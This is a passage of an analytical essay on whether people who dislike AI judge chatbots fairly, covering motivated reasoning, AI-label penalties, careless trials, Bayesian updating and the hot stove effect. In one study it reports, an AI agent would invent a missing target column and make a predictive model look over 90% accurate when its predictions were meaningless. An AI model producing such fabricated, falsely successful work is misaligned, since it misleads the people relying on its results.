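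Ditto and Lopez did not study software, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Suppose someone who hopes a chatbot will fail asks it to summarize a report. If the summary contains a mistake, they have the result they wanted and close the window. If the summary is good, they check it against the original, try a harder report, and wonder whether the first one was in the chatbot's training data. These checks are sensible, but doing them only after a success is biased.

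A person who treats each success as a reason to keep testing, and the first failure as the final result, will reject almost any tool that makes mistakes. If a chatbot gets nine tasks in ten right, the chance of at least one failure is 65% within ten tries and 88% within twenty. Stopping at the first failure would do no harm if the person counted every try, because nine good answers and one bad one are still good evidence that the tool is useful.

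### Critics who reason better

In a well-known study of strong opinions, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they changed the law, and the other compared neighboring states with different laws. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the students could not simply have been objecting to a poor method.

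Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. After reading the mixed evidence, they also reported holding their original views more strongly. As Lord and colleagues predicted, the same two studies had apparently driven the sides further apart.

Later research has supported the unequal ratings more than the hardening of views. Lord and colleagues had asked the students how much their opinions had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues instead compared opinions before and after in 1993, they did not find the same polarization. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, under conditions that should have favored a backlash. They found none, and on average people moved towards the evidence they were given. Someone who dislikes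 AI may therefore judge good news about it harshly, but there is little reason to expect the news to make them dislike it more.

Wanting a claim to be false can improve a person's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, suggest that people ask of a welcome claim "Can I believe this?" and of an unwelcome one "Must I believe this?" They tested this with a puzzle that uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is to turn over the E and the 7, because only these could break the rule. Only about a fifth of people get this right. Most forget the 7, and many turn over the 4, which could fit the rule but not break it.

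Dawson and colleagues replaced the letters and numbers with claims that some people would want to reject. In the first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they had scored high or low. They then tested the claim that everyone with a high score (or, for other students, a low score) in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Of the students whose type was supposedly at risk, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the rest. In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". When the stereotype insulted their own group, 52% succeeded, compared with 16% of everyone else. Only 14% succeeded with a flattering stereotype about their own group, so familiarity with the group doesn't explain the difference.

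These are large differences from small samples. In the first experiment, the 46% was 11 of 24 students and the 10% was 2 of 20. The second experiment tested the same idea with different material, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication.

If the result holds, people who hope AI will fail should be good at testing a company's claim that its model is reliable, because they will look for cases where it fails. They should be much worse at testing the claim that AI is useless, because disproving it requires looking for a task the tool does well, and they don't want to find one. Enthusiasts have the opposite weakness, so companies would benefit from having people who dislike their products test them.

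### Doubt without a wish

All these experiments face an objection that Kunda traces to the 1970s. People may scrutinize unwelcome news more closely because they find it implausible, given what they already believe. Most students in Ditto and Lopez's experiment presumably thought they were healthy, so a sign of a dangerous deficiency was surprising as well as unwelcome. Anyone whose bathroom scales show a sudden loss of ten kilos will weigh themselves again, even if they want it to be true.

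The objection applies fully to AI. Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot can summarize tax rulings reliably, and a colleague thinks there is a 60% chance. Each asks for a summary and gets one that looks right. Suppose also that a reliable tool would always produce such a summary and an unreliable one would do so 40% of the time. The accountant should now think the chance that the tool is reliable is about 12%, and the colleague about 79%. The accountant therefore has a strong reason to check the summary line by line, and the colleague has less reason to. If the summary had been plainly wrong, the accountant would have expected that and might reasonably have stopped. The colleague might have suspected a badly worded request and tried again.

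Unequal scrutiny alone does not prove a motive. The accountant looks like someone who wants AI to fail, because he or she examines its successes more strictly than its failures. But the accountant may have no feelings about AI, or may even hope to be proved wrong.

Prior belief doesn't excuse everything. Lord and colleagues accepted that people may reasonably doubt a study because it conflicts with what they know. They objected when people then treated both the study they had dismissed and the agreeable one they had accepted uncritically as fresh support for the belief that led them to judge the two so differently. The accountant can fairly set aside a good summary as a probable fluke, but can't then count it as another case of AI failing to prove itself. Motivated reasoning can also shape the prior belief itself. If the accountant formed a low opinion of AI by reading only about chatbot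 blunders, because they enjoyed those stories, then their doubt today may be honest, but what they wanted to believe has indirectly shaped it.

The puzzle experiments don't fully separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. Dawson and colleagues note that people also do better at the card puzzle when they test rules they already suspect are false, even with no personal stake. Women may find "All women are bad drivers" more offensive than men do, but they may also find it less believable. The experiment on early death separates the two better, because emotional and unemotional students had little reason to hold different beliefs about monks and rabbis and differed mainly in what they wanted to be true.

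Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a general criticism of two common experimental designs. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same method to everyone but change the result, so that it pleases some people and annoys others. Lord and colleagues' experiment is close to this. In Party Cues, researchers keep the information the same but change who endorses it. Either change is supposed to affect people's reasoning only through what they want to believe, but it also alters how plausible the result seems or how reliable the source seems, which would affect even someone with no political wishes.

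A better study would vary what people want to be true while keeping their prior beliefs the same. Researchers could ask people how well they expect a chatbot to do on a set of tasks, then randomly promise half of them a bonus if it does well and the other half a bonus if it does badly. Random assignment would give the two groups the same prior beliefs on average. Everyone would see the same answers, check as many as they liked and earn a further reward for an accurate verdict. If the people who would gain from failure stopped checking sooner after a bad answer than the others did, their wish for the chatbot to fail would be the likely cause. The bonus would have to depend on the chatbot's actual performance, because otherwise people might give whichever verdict paid best. Even then, wanting a few dollars may be a poor substitute for disliking AI.

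In "The Fake News Effect", the economist Michael Thaler found a way to study wishes that people already have. He asked people factual questions with political overtones and had them give guesses they thought were as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Their own beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other, but they still put more trust in the one that suited their politics. Motivated reasoning therefore seems to exist apart from prior belief. The same method would work with AI. People who dislike it could guess how many of a hundred questions a chatbot will answer correctly, and researchers could test whether they put more trust in a message that the true number is lower than in one that it is higher.

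### The same work with a different label

Experiments in which people judge the same work under different labels provide more direct evidence on AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, most of whom read pieces that ChatGPT had written. In each experiment, the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the author was an AI and others that it was a person, usually described only as "a participant in a prior study". Other researchers have changed the labels on translations (*Human or machine?*, 2026), artworks (*Where does the bias begin?*, 2026), short stories (*Know Your Author*, 2026) and arguments about public policy (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026).

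| Work | AI label | Human label | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, 16 experiments | – | – | 6.2% lower on average | Raj and colleagues |
| Translations, quality out of 15 | 12.35 | 13.67 | 9.7% lower | *Human or machine?* |
| Artworks, interest | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.7% lower | *Where does the bias begin?* |
| Short stories, overall rating | 4.52 | 4.72 | 4.2% lower, within chance | *Know Your Author* |
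| Policy arguments, shift in support out of 100 | – | – | 1 point less, within chance | *Labeling messages* |

The average for creative writing comes from *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an account from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The short-story result doesn't contradict that average, because *Know Your Author* had only 254 participants in three groups, and a 6% penalty would be about 0.3 points, too small for groups of that size to detect reliably.

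Raj and colleagues also took five prizewinning stories from a magazine's competitions, presumably written without AI, and told some readers that an AI had written them. Those readers rated the stories 0.39 points lower. The drop was the same when readers heard that a person had written the stories with an AI's help. Poor writing by ChatGPT therefore can't explain the penalty. Readers' familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference to it either, which is evidence against inexperience as the cause.

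In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose which of two passages better matched a given literary style. They picked the AI's passage 55.3% of the time when they didn't know who had written it, and 47.8% when they did. Changing the labels to "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" made little difference. AI models that judged the same passages also showed the bias. Models have no jobs to lose and presumably no attachment to human literature, so they probably picked up the association from their training text. Some readers may likewise be applying a learned rule of thumb, without wanting the AI to do badly.

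#### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

A wider meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people, covering reactions to AI advisers and services as well as to labeled work. On average, people responded less favorably to AI than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations. At that gap, a person judging the human version would give a higher rating than a person judging the AI version about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. The gap varied by comparison and period. It was 0.27 against human experts but practically zero against people without expertise, and it was 0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 but 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. Where researchers described the AI as better than the human, the gap was 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

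People who merely doubt AI would become more favorable as they came to think it more capable. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, supports this. MIT Sloan reports that people preferred AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales, where they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they preferred the human, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People with a fixed grudge against AI would not distinguish between tasks in this way, though these average results can't rule out that some individuals hold such a grudge.

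The label had no detectable effect on how much the policy arguments persuaded people, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The arguments shifted people's views by almost ten points on average. Perhaps readers judge an argument by its content, whereas they read a story partly to connect with its author. Viewers were also less biased in how much they liked the artworks when the researchers gave them cues to the works' meaning.

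#### Dislike of AI or liking for people

AI-labeled work can score lower than human-labeled work because readers mark down AI or because they mark up people. Unlabeled work should help to show which, since a dislike of AI should put AI-labeled work below it and a preference for people should put human-labeled work above it. In *Know Your Author*, the unlabeled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, which gives no hint of a dislike of AI, though the differences could all be due to chance. But unlabeled work is not really a neutral baseline, because readers also guess who wrote it. In the policy experiment, 39% of those who saw no label thought that a person had written the message and 31% thought that an AI had.

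The reasons readers gave point more towards valuing people. According to the *Online Appendix* to Raj and colleagues' paper, readers found AI-labeled writing less authentic, and this accounted statistically for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, whereas a sense that AI threatened their identity did not. In one experiment, the AI label lowered readers' estimates of the effort behind a piece by 1.2 points. Among readers who gave the same estimate of effort, those who saw the AI label rated the writing slightly higher than those who didn't. These analyses can't establish causes, since someone who dislikes a story for any reason may then call it inauthentic and lazy.

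The effect of the AI label sometimes depended on the story's subject too. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, the label reduced enjoyment of stories about humans from 5.11 to 4.73, but enjoyment of stories about aliens was nearly the same with and without it (4.55 and 4.56). Readers may have felt that the AI was at less of a disadvantage there, since human authors have no experience of being an alien either. But Berg and colleagues tried many such changes, and none reliably removed the penalty.

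Two further findings suggest that readers care about what the human contributed, and both could hold even if readers don't think AI writes badly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* that ratings of essays and stories fell especially when AI had supplied new content. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that, across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, people who admitted to using AI lost some of others' trust.

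Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on what people are judging. Someone who enjoys a poem less after learning that nobody felt what it describes has not misjudged anything, just as a collector may want an original painting and not a perfect copy. The accuracy of a translation, however, depends only on the text. In *Human or machine?*, people gave AI-labeled translations lower scores and made more changes to them, 7.48 on average compared with 6.35. They may have wanted to find faults, or remembered how often machine translations had contained them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the label changes both what people might want to find and what they have reason to expect, which is the weakness Tappin and colleagues describe.

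The size of the penalty matters as much as its cause for the five-step explanation, because losing a few percent of its score would make a useful tool seem useless only to someone already close to giving up. The participants were also rating finished work. They did not have to think of a task, word a request or decide whether to try again, and dislike could affect each of these more than it affects a rating. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, offers a hint of this. Those who knew from the start that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its content. They may have read it less carefully, and people who expect rubbish from a chatbot may likewise put little effort into testing it.

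## What a short, low-effort trial can show

In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White, known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, recalls dismissing AI tools and later changing her mind. In the first months of excitement over chatbots, ethical concerns made her reluctant to try them at all. When she did, the results ranged from mediocre to unhelpful, and she "was quick to internally dismiss the technology as more or less useless". She explains that learning to word requests takes time, and she had none to spare. Her early tests might be called a low-effort trial, one so short or careless that a useful tool could easily fail it.

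As the hype grew, White decided she ought to know what the tools could do and went back to them. In her examples from April 2024, she uses them for proofreading and small programming jobs. She compares this to giving work to "an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern", and still thinks the benefits are small compared with the drawbacks.

This is one person's memory, but it matches the five steps unusually closely. White had moral doubts, ran a hurried test and drew a general verdict from it. She later changed her mind about whether the tools were useful because her work gave her a reason to look again, which most people don't have. She did not change her mind about whether they were worth the harm.

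A trial like White's first one can mislead because the person used a weak version of the tool, gave it a task it happened to be bad at, or didn't know how to ask.

### Weak versions

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, posted about a growing gap in how people understood AI's abilities. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it shape their opinion too much. They were laughing at its blunders, while people who paid up to $200 a month for agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and used them for technical work were watching the agents finish programming jobs that would take a person days or weeks. Karpathy was judging from his own social media feed, so the post doesn't show how common either group is.

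One of his examples was ChatGPT's voice mode, which people had filmed answering very simple questions badly. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the post on his blog, pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model than users might expect. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Someone who first tried ChatGPT by voice in spring 2026 was therefore judging a model about two years behind, probably without knowing it.

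Users of the same company's products may also be judging different models. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Opus, then its most capable class of model in wide use, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for general office work. A programmer and a casual user who disagree about Claude may therefore both be right about the model they used.

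None of this matters much if the free version already does what a person wants, as it may for most people. Karpathy partly concedes this in his own post, writing that ordinary requests for search, writing and advice had not seen the most dramatic gains. One reason is that companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully and works best where a computer can check the result. A computer can test whether a program works, but nobody can write such a test for a letter of condolence. The other reason is that programming tools earn more money.

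Most people's requests are ordinary. In Anthropic's June data, the most common products of a chat were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). A March report by Anthropic (2026) found that paying users of its chat app, who could choose any model, chose Opus, the best one, for only 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. A cheaper model may have been good enough for the rest, although usage limits may have discouraged some users from choosing Opus.

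"You only tried the free version" is a good reply to someone who says AI can't write software, but a poor one to someone who wanted help with letters and thought the results were bad, unless the free version has also changed since then.

### Unsuitable tasks

AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, and a newcomer can't easily tell which. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which business consultants worked with or without a chatbot. The chatbot helped weaker consultants catch up with stronger ones on tasks within the model's ability, but on a task outside it, consultants who had the chatbot were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked alone.

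A sceptic naturally tests a chatbot on the hardest part of their own job, because they can judge the answer and would be impressed by a success. But the chatbot is also most likely to fail there. In conversations with Claude from November 2025, the success rate fell as the work became more complex, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. If the sceptic instead asks something trivial, such as the capital of Peru, the chatbot will probably answer correctly, but so will a search engine, and the sceptic learns nothing about what else the chatbot could do for them.

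A failure on one task is still decent evidence about that task. If a translator wants a chatbot only for legal contracts and it translates one badly, the translator has little reason to test it on other tasks. But the translator would be wrong to conclude from this that the chatbot is useless to everyone.

### Knowing how to ask

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines skill at using AI as two abilities: wording requests precisely, and checking the answers for errors, bias and relevance. A vague request tends to get a vague answer, which spoils the trial. Poor checking can also spoil a trial, though less obviously, by making a useful answer look like a failure. White asked Claude to proofread one of her newsletters, and it returned eight points. Four were real mistakes, and a fifth was a real mistake inside a quotation. The others included a suggestion that several correct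 dates in 2024 should have been in 2023. White counted the trial as a success because she could quickly dismiss the false alarms. Someone less sure of their own text, or keener to see the tool fail, might have counted it as a failure because of the error about dates.

Skill matters more in some settings than in others. *Verified, not generated* also describes research in which beginners gained the most from AI. Inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones, and novices in customer support did best with an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. In these cases, the tool supplied expertise that the beginners lacked, or worked on tasks it did reliably well. People did worse when they had to decide for themselves what to accept and how far to rely on the tool, as anyone alone with a new chatbot must.

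In March 2024, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that far fewer than 20% of the people in any group he spoke to had even tried a model as good as GPT-4, and that fewer than 5% had spent "the required 10 hours to know how they tick" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Ten hours was a rule of thumb for learning how models work, and companies have since replaced the models he was describing. It is also a lot to ask of someone who doubts that a tool is useful, because if they see a 30% chance that it is, ten hours of testing are worthwhile only if a useful tool would save them more than 33 hours.

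### How much one failure should count

Suppose this person, who starts with a 30% belief that the tool is useful, gives it one task and it fails. Suppose also that, with careful use, a useful tool would succeed on 60% of their tasks and a useless one on 20%. The chance of a failure is then 40% if the tool is useful and 80% if it is useless. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result supports a claim, is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 0.5 gives 1.5 to 7, or about an 18% chance that the tool is useful.

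Now suppose the person typed one vague line while doing something else. The useful tool might then fail on 70% of tasks. If the useless tool still fails on 80%, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.875, and the person's belief that the tool is useful should fall only to about 27%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, careful use | 0.5 | 18% |
| One failure, careless use | 0.875 | 27% |
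| Five failures, careless use | 0.51 | 18% |
| One success, careful use | 3 | 56% |
| One success, careless use | 1.5 | 39% |

The person's mistake is to treat a careless trial as a careful one. About five careless failures justify the same drop in belief that the tool is useful as one careful failure. If the person reads all five as careful, their belief falls to about 1%, when it should be about 18%. Even 18% is too low if the five attempts were the same vague request in slightly different words, because those failures share a cause and together are little more evidence than one failure.

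The example assumes that carelessness doesn't lower the useless tool's success rate. If it halved both tools' rates, to 30% and 10%, one careless failure should lower the belief to 25%, still well above 18%. Careless successes are also weak evidence, as the last row shows, so an enthusiast amazed by one lucky answer makes the same mistake in the other direction.

Mistaking a careless test for a careful one makes only a modest difference after a single failure. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the tool is useful should drop to 18% after a careful test fails and 27% after a careless one, but they already thought the tool was probably useless. Someone who starts at 70% should drop to 54% or 67%, so even if they confuse the two tests, they will still think the tool is more likely useful than not. One failure is never proof, even after the most careful test. To become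 nearly certain from a short trial that a tool is useless, a person has to be nearly certain beforehand, misread several failures, or stop weighing evidence once a result suits them.

A careless trial may also be a fair test. If someone will always type one vague line while doing something else, a 30% success rate in the trial is what they can expect from the tool. A tool for the general public should arguably tolerate vague requests, and people don't usually blame themselves when a household appliance takes hours of practice to use. The trial misleads only if the person would get better at using the tool with practice.

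### Whether practice helps

People who signed up for Claude earlier seem to have more success with it, according to Anthropic's March report. In a week of conversations in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than everyone else to have a successful conversation. The two groups brought different tasks, and the difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as working out what a company is worth. It was about 4 points after further controls for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, which is a limitation.

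The bigger problem is that dissatisfied people leave. Imagine that half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and that nobody improves. New users average 70%. If a tenth of the first half and seven-tenths of the second half give up within six months, the people who remain average 75%, which produces the full 5-point gap without any learning. Comparing people who have the same task doesn't solve this, because they can still differ in patience or in how clearly they write. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that it can't see the people who signed up a year ago and left, who are the ones that matter here.

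Following the same individuals over time avoids part of the difficulty. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. From early on, heavy users wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks and completed more of them than light users. Individuals' messages became 6–10% more complex over time and their completion rate rose by 0–2%, while the differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. If Claude's users are similar, most of the gap Anthropic found comes from which users stay rather than from individuals improving.

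Hicke and Tomlinson's measure of completion is poor, so they could have missed some real improvement. A small AI model judged whether conversations were complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it. In a second set of logs, Hicke and Tomlinson found that conversations marked incomplete often had no concrete task, such as when the user typed just "Hi". This is a flaw in the measure, but it also suggests how some people try out a chatbot.

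People may learn little from use because they settle into habits early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 people and two older ChatGPT models, from April 2023 to May 2024. Within about five conversations, regular users had settled on two to four ways of wording a request, although they kept bringing new kinds of task. Those whose first requests varied more in wording kept using the chatbot longer. Early experiments could help people find something that works, or keen people could just experiment more and stay longer. Users started varying their wording again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to the better GPT-4.

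Neither team can say much about people who try a chatbot only once, because Zhu and colleagues left out anyone with three or fewer conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison over time left out anyone active on fewer than four days. Both sets of logs also predate the wide use of agents.

Teaching people how to use an AI tool seems to help them more than leaving them to practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which gathers results from many trials, describes one in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering with lecture slides alone or with an AI assistant. Some of those with the assistant also had a structured method for writing requests. On a later test without AI, the students with the method scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides-only group, a large gain. Those with the assistant but no method scored only 0.09 above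 it. They had little benefit to notice, so they could have wrongly concluded that the assistant was no help with studying.

In another randomized trial, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a brief lesson during an introductory programming course led students to write requests better suited to learning. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports that 27 people rated their own skills higher after a course on Claude Code, and that beginners' ratings rose most, by 1.18 points on a five-point scale. Self-ratings after a course are weak evidence, since people like to think they have learned something. The two randomized trials are stronger evidence, but they tested how students learn or write requests, and neither shows that a lesson makes people who had written off a chatbot find it more useful.

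This makes Mollick's ten hours look doubtful as a general rule. A person may learn hardly anything from ten hours of the same three kinds of request, while a short lesson at the start could make a brief trial much fairer. This also partly answers the objection about the kettle. Many people would keep getting poor results if they carried on the same way, so their careless trial was a reasonable forecast, but showing them what to do could change it.

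### Whether dislike makes people try less

In the five-step explanation, people who dislike AI put little effort into testing it, so they get worse results. White's story fits this, although she blamed a lack of time. A few experiments come close to testing the explanation by giving people a good or bad impression of an AI before they use it.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about mental health. According to MIT News, they recruited 310 people and told them one of three things, chosen at random: that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about them, or that it would try to deceive them. About half of each group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program that follows fixed rules. These are the averages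 for the people who talked to GPT-3:

| Measure | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1–7) | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| Effective advice (1–7) | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| Would talk to it again (1–7) | 3.63 | 3.48 | 4.52 |
| Own effort (1–20) | 8.50 | 8.42 | 9.26 |
| Length of conversation | 45.3 | 41.8 | 43.5 |

A good impression of the chatbot raised its ratings, while a bad one lowered people's trust in it but otherwise left their responses similar to those of people told it had no motives. Most relevant here, people who expected manipulation reported about as much effort as the others, and the differences in conversation length could easily be due to chance.

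The bad impression had a weak effect partly because most people didn't believe it. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of those who were told the chatbot was manipulative came to see it as malicious. Scientific American reports that most people in all three groups had the experience they had been led to expect, but the ratings fit Axios' account better. People who saw the chatbot as malicious gave it only 2.38 for trustworthiness, so the "manipulative" group could hardly have averaged 3.81 if most of its members had seen it that way.

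Conversations went differently for the few people who thought that the chatbot meant harm. Both their messages and GPT-3's replies became more negative as they went on. This suggests that dislike may worsen results even when people try just as hard, because a modern chatbot picks up the user's tone. But a bad conversation could also have persuaded people that the chatbot meant harm. These people didn't cut their conversations short, either. Their conversations averaged 50.4 in length, compared with 40.7 for people who thought that the chatbot cared, though that difference is within chance.

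Expectations also made no detectable difference to how people rated ELIZA. All three groups gave its advice average scores between 1.09 and 1.26 out of 7. If a tool is bad enough, people rate it badly whatever they expected. Opinions of GPT-3 varied more, even among people who had been told the same thing about it. One person in the "no motives" group was "absolutely amazed by this AI", while another called it a "typical worthless attempt at a trend".

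#### Help from an AI that isn't there

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, those who believed in the AI expected to do better. In the second, they also thought afterwards that they had done better, but they didn't make significantly fewer errors in either experiment.

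Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether a negative description of an AI would lower people's expectations of it. Their 64 participants had to recognize letters that flashed on a screen, with a supposed AI setting the pace for half of the session. Some were told that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The others were told that it had made performance worse, raised stress and was unreliable. The description made no detectable difference to their expectations. On average, people estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They were slightly more accurate when they thought the AI was on, at 90.1% correct compared with 89.4%.

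Kloft and colleagues suspected that some people hadn't taken in the warning, so they gave it to another 90 people online and made about half of them pass a test on it first. Those who had to pass the test no longer expected more correct answers with the AI than without it, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall, even though they had just shown that they understood a warning that said the opposite.

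These results are weaker evidence about people who dislike AI than they seem. The experimenters tried to create low expectations and mostly failed, so they couldn't observe how low expectations affect effort. Only 27 of the 64 participants in the letter task fully believed that the AI was real. Reading a discouraging paragraph from a researcher a few minutes before the task is also a poor substitute for resenting AI companies for two years.

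#### Twenty professionals and a missing column

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) measured people's existing attitudes in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. In a study from October 2026, they watched 20 designers, product managers, programmers and data scientists at a large technology company spend 30 minutes working with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record whether anyone had left, as noted in the instructions. Without intervention, the agent would invent the missing column from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the model would appear over 90% accurate even though its predictions were meaningless.

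Before starting, participants said how much they trusted AI with this kind of work and how comfortable they were handing it over. Those with more trust tended to be more confident in the result (a correlation of .68), more engaged (.62) and more satisfied with the AI (.53). Ma and colleagues found no evidence that their work was more complete or more valid.

The participant who trusted the AI least was a designer with little data science experience. She felt uncomfortable asking it to do something she couldn't do herself. She finished 63% of the task, compared with 50% for the typical participant, but gave herself the lowest possible ratings for success and confidence. She also reported a heavy mental load, which is evidence against the idea that distrustful people don't try. If she had been testing the agent for her own use, she might well have rejected it, even though she did better with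 it than most of her colleagues.

With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about .45 to be distinguishable from chance, so this study would miss a moderate effect of trust on quality. Only six participants had low trust, and someone can distrust an agent with data science without disliking AI. Most importantly, Ma and colleagues paid people $100 and sat beside them for two hours, so nobody could give up after typing one line, which is how low trust is supposed to lead to poor results.

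Together, the experiments suggest that people's attitudes toward AI affect how they judge a session with it more than how hard they work or how well the session goes. Someone who dislikes AI could then give a useful tool a serious trial and still reject it, because the same results leave them less satisfied. In that case, telling them to try harder wouldn't address why they rejected it.

But none of these researchers measured how hard people who already dislike AI try when they are free to stop. Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closest by measuring the length of conversations, though they had assigned the attitudes at random. For now, the evidence that dislike leads to careless trials is mainly stories like White's.

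AI companies could test whether people who disliked AI when they began using it wrote shorter requests, corrected fewer mistakes or gave up sooner. For its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to records of how they used Claude. The same method could work here if the survey included a question about whether people liked AI when they began. But Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, and the same cutoff would exclude most of the people who gave up after a brief trial.

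## Why people do not try again after a bad first experience

Molly White went back to AI tools because her work gave her a reason to. Someone who has no such reason and whose first try went badly will probably not try again, and so will never learn whether that try was typical. This can happen even to people who have nothing against AI and who judge what they see fairly.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit even on a cold one. People tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. If a lucky start makes them overrate something, they keep using it and soon find out, but if an unlucky start makes them underrate it, they stay away and the error lasts.

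Denrell and March showed that ordinary learning from experience produces a bias against risky and new options, even without a dislike of risk. This bias can help explain why people and organizations seem to resist change, which is usually attributed to temperament. An outdated verdict on AI is therefore not, by itself, a sign of prejudice.

### An hour a week

Suppose that each week an AI tool is equally likely to save a user four hours or waste two, so that it saves one hour a week on average. Each user keeps a running average of their own results and quits once that average falls below zero.

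After one week, half of the users have quit, believing that the tool adds two hours of work a week. The other half believe that it saves four hours a week. Both groups are wrong, but the average of their beliefs, a saving of one hour a week, is correct.

In the second week, only the lucky half use the tool. Half of them save another four hours, so their running average stays at four. The rest lose two hours, and their average drops to one. The lucky half now estimate an average gain of 2.5 hours, which is closer to the truth, while those who quit still estimate a loss of two. The average estimate across both groups is a gain of a quarter of an hour, below the true gain of one hour.

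| Average belief (hours saved a week) | Good first week | Bad first week | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| After 2 weeks | 2.5 | −2 | 0.25 |
| After 3 weeks | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| After 4 weeks | 1.75 | −2 | −0.13 |
| Eventually | 0.68 | −2 | −0.66 |

If this continues, about 62% of people eventually quit, and on average people end up believing that the tool loses them about 40 minutes a week. Each person's belief accurately reflects their own experience, and nobody wanted the tool to fail.

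The hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so never find out whether it would go better next time, depends on uneven results. A tool that saved exactly one hour every week would lose no users this way. Chatbots often give a very good answer to one request and an invented one to the next, so they should lose more users to this effect than a more consistent tool with the same average performance.

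### Using a tool less instead of quitting

Few people can avoid AI completely, and many who were disappointed by a chatbot still use one now and then. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains in such cases, as long as people try something less often after a bad start than after a good one.

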